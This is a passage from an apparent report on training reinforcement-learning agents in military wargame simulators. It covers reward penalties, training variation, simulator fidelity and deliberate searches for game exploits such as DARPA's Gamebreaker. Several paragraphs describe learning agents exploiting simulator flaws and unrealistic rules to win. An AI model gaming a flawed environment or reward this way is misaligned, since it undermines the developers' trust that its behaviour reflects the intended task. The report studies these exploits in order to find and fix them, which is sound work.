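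Penalties work best when equally good alternatives exist. Walsh and colleagues used an optimizer, not a learning agent, to plan a day of air missions, then added a penalty for combining aircraft from different bases. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the total value of the missions stayed at 35,111. But a penalty can suppress a discovery. If the Have Remy engineers had penalized pushing instead of pulling, nobody would have seen the odd turn in flight.

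Designers who don't know the correct value of a rule can vary it during training. The battles run no slower, though the agent may need more of them. But the designers still have to choose the range of values and how often each one occurs, and that choice can determine which tactic the agent learns. Suppose a bold plan wins 90 percent of battles against short-range missiles and 20 percent against long-range ones, a cautious plan wins 65 percent against either, and the agent can't tell which missiles it faces. If 80 percent of the training battles have short-range missiles, the bold plan wins 76 percent of the time and the agent learns it. If half do, the bold plan wins only 55 percent and the agent learns the cautious one.

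Variation also helps less if it leaves out the conditions the system will face. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) describes work at the Dutch research organization TNO on programs that distinguish sonar targets from clutter. Programs trained only on simulated seas other than the one they were tested on consistently did worst. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying the terrain, equipment and locations in training, but say it is still an open question how much variation an agent needs.

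The remaining repair is to add detail, which can replace a crude rule with a better one but slows training. On the same type of cloud computer, Chance and colleagues' agents trained at 85 steps a second in Command: Modern Operations and 735 in RET, which leaves out morale, fatigue and fuel. Their RET agent needed 40 million steps, which took about 16 hours but would take more than five days at 85 steps a second. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed and the researchers ran 128 copies of RET at once but only three of Command. Möbius and colleagues trained for a billion steps in seven days, which would take about 136 days at 85 steps a second.

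### Which details are worth adding

More detail doesn't always make a simulator more accurate. Heslinga and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a simulation replicates the real world, so a simple model can have high fidelity if its units behave realistically. A detailed model of a future war may contain thousands of guesses.

In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar of the US Naval War College warn that assumptions about enemy behavior compound across thousands of ships, aircraft and vehicles, and that human players may start trying to "beat the machine" instead of learning to fight. During training, a learning agent only tries to beat the machine. Compton and colleagues are more positive about using models to work out which sensors can detect which units, because that depends more on physics. This suggests adding detail to the simulated radar before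 adding it to the simulated enemy commander's decisions.

Experiments can also help developers choose. Heslinga and colleagues at TNO built a simple simulation of soldiers clearing a village house by house. They compared it with recordings of a 20-hour exercise in a Dutch training village, where laser equipment registered hits and a tracking system followed 96 participants, including vehicles. They varied how far the simulated soldiers could see, how fast they moved and how often their shots succeeded, and treated each combination of settings as a separate simulator.

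For each simulator, the researchers measured how closely the simulated soldiers' paths matched the real ones. They also used the simulator's data to fit a formula that predicted the remaining mission time from the number of houses secured. Simulators with more realistic movement tended to produce better predictions, although the correlation was fairly low. It was strongest when the measure of realism weighted where soldiers went much more heavily than when they got there.

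A measure like this could save developers from training a new system after every adjustment. But the study covers one exercise and does not separate the effects of sight, speed and shooting. The formula also only made predictions and never chose a plan, so it could not search for errors to exploit as a learning agent does. A simulator could reproduce most movements well and still wrongly let a tank cross a wadi.

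Walsh and colleagues' sensor experiment is closer to what developers need because it changed one component and retrained a learning agent. But they measured only how well the agent performed one task, not whether its combat tactics changed. A fuller study could retrain a TigerClaw agent with more realistic sensors in one run, limited fuel in another and breakpoints in a third. If limited fuel left the agent's tactics unchanged and realistic sensors led it to use scouts, developers could keep the simple fuel rule in that scenario and use the extra computation for the sensors.

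### Looking for exploits on purpose

DARPA's Gamebreaker program sought to find what would unbalance a game. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) reports that the agency chose nine teams, which started work in May 2020. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Gamebreaker*, offered each team up to $1 million over 18 months to study at least two games. DARPA considered a game balanced if players of equal skill each won about half the time. The teams had to measure balance, work out what it depended on and find the smallest changes that would upset it. They also had to predict the effects of changes that the government chose, so that they couldn't succeed just by tailoring a method to their own examples.

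Game companies look for imbalances to remove them, but DARPA hoped to find some that US forces could use. Northrop Grumman's team searched Command: Modern Operations for "broken states," in which one player gains an unexpected advantage within the rules (Breaking Defense, *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*, 2020). Such an advantage could come from a clever use of real weapons or from a weapon that the game models badly, so any broken state would need further testing.

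DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues at Purdue University presented interim results in October 2020 in *Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a neural network on games of MicroRTS, a small strategy game. At each moment, the network predicted the winner and the remaining time from the map and from numbers such as each side's total health. A second method ranked the features behind the predictions. In one example, the important features were one player's horizontal position and the opponent's units and health. The team then tried moving that player's units toward the enemy base and reducing the enemy's health. Weakening the enemy obviously helps, so the example shows that the method can recognize an advantage, but not that it can discover a hidden exploit.

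Defense Daily reported that the final demonstrations would take place in August and September 2021. DARPA's page describes the program as complete but gives no results.

The Nextgov opinion column *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save the Real World* doubted from the start that one AI could break many different games. It argued that players quickly find the flaws in a new game and developers then fix them. That process is less reliable for a military simulator, which usually has far fewer players to find its flaws.

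Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used learning agents at Electronic Arts to find exploits and bugs in games. Because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single solution, later work at the company trained a varied group of agents. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) had such a group try to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In one experiment, the agents found six scoring exploits, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

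*Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) describes another method, which searches for the settings at which a game stops being balanced. In a combat simulator, a similar search might show how much farther a missile would have to fly before a suspicious tactic stopped winning. If one search found five faults in TigerClaw, developers could also save training time by fixing them all before the next five-day run instead of retraining after each one.
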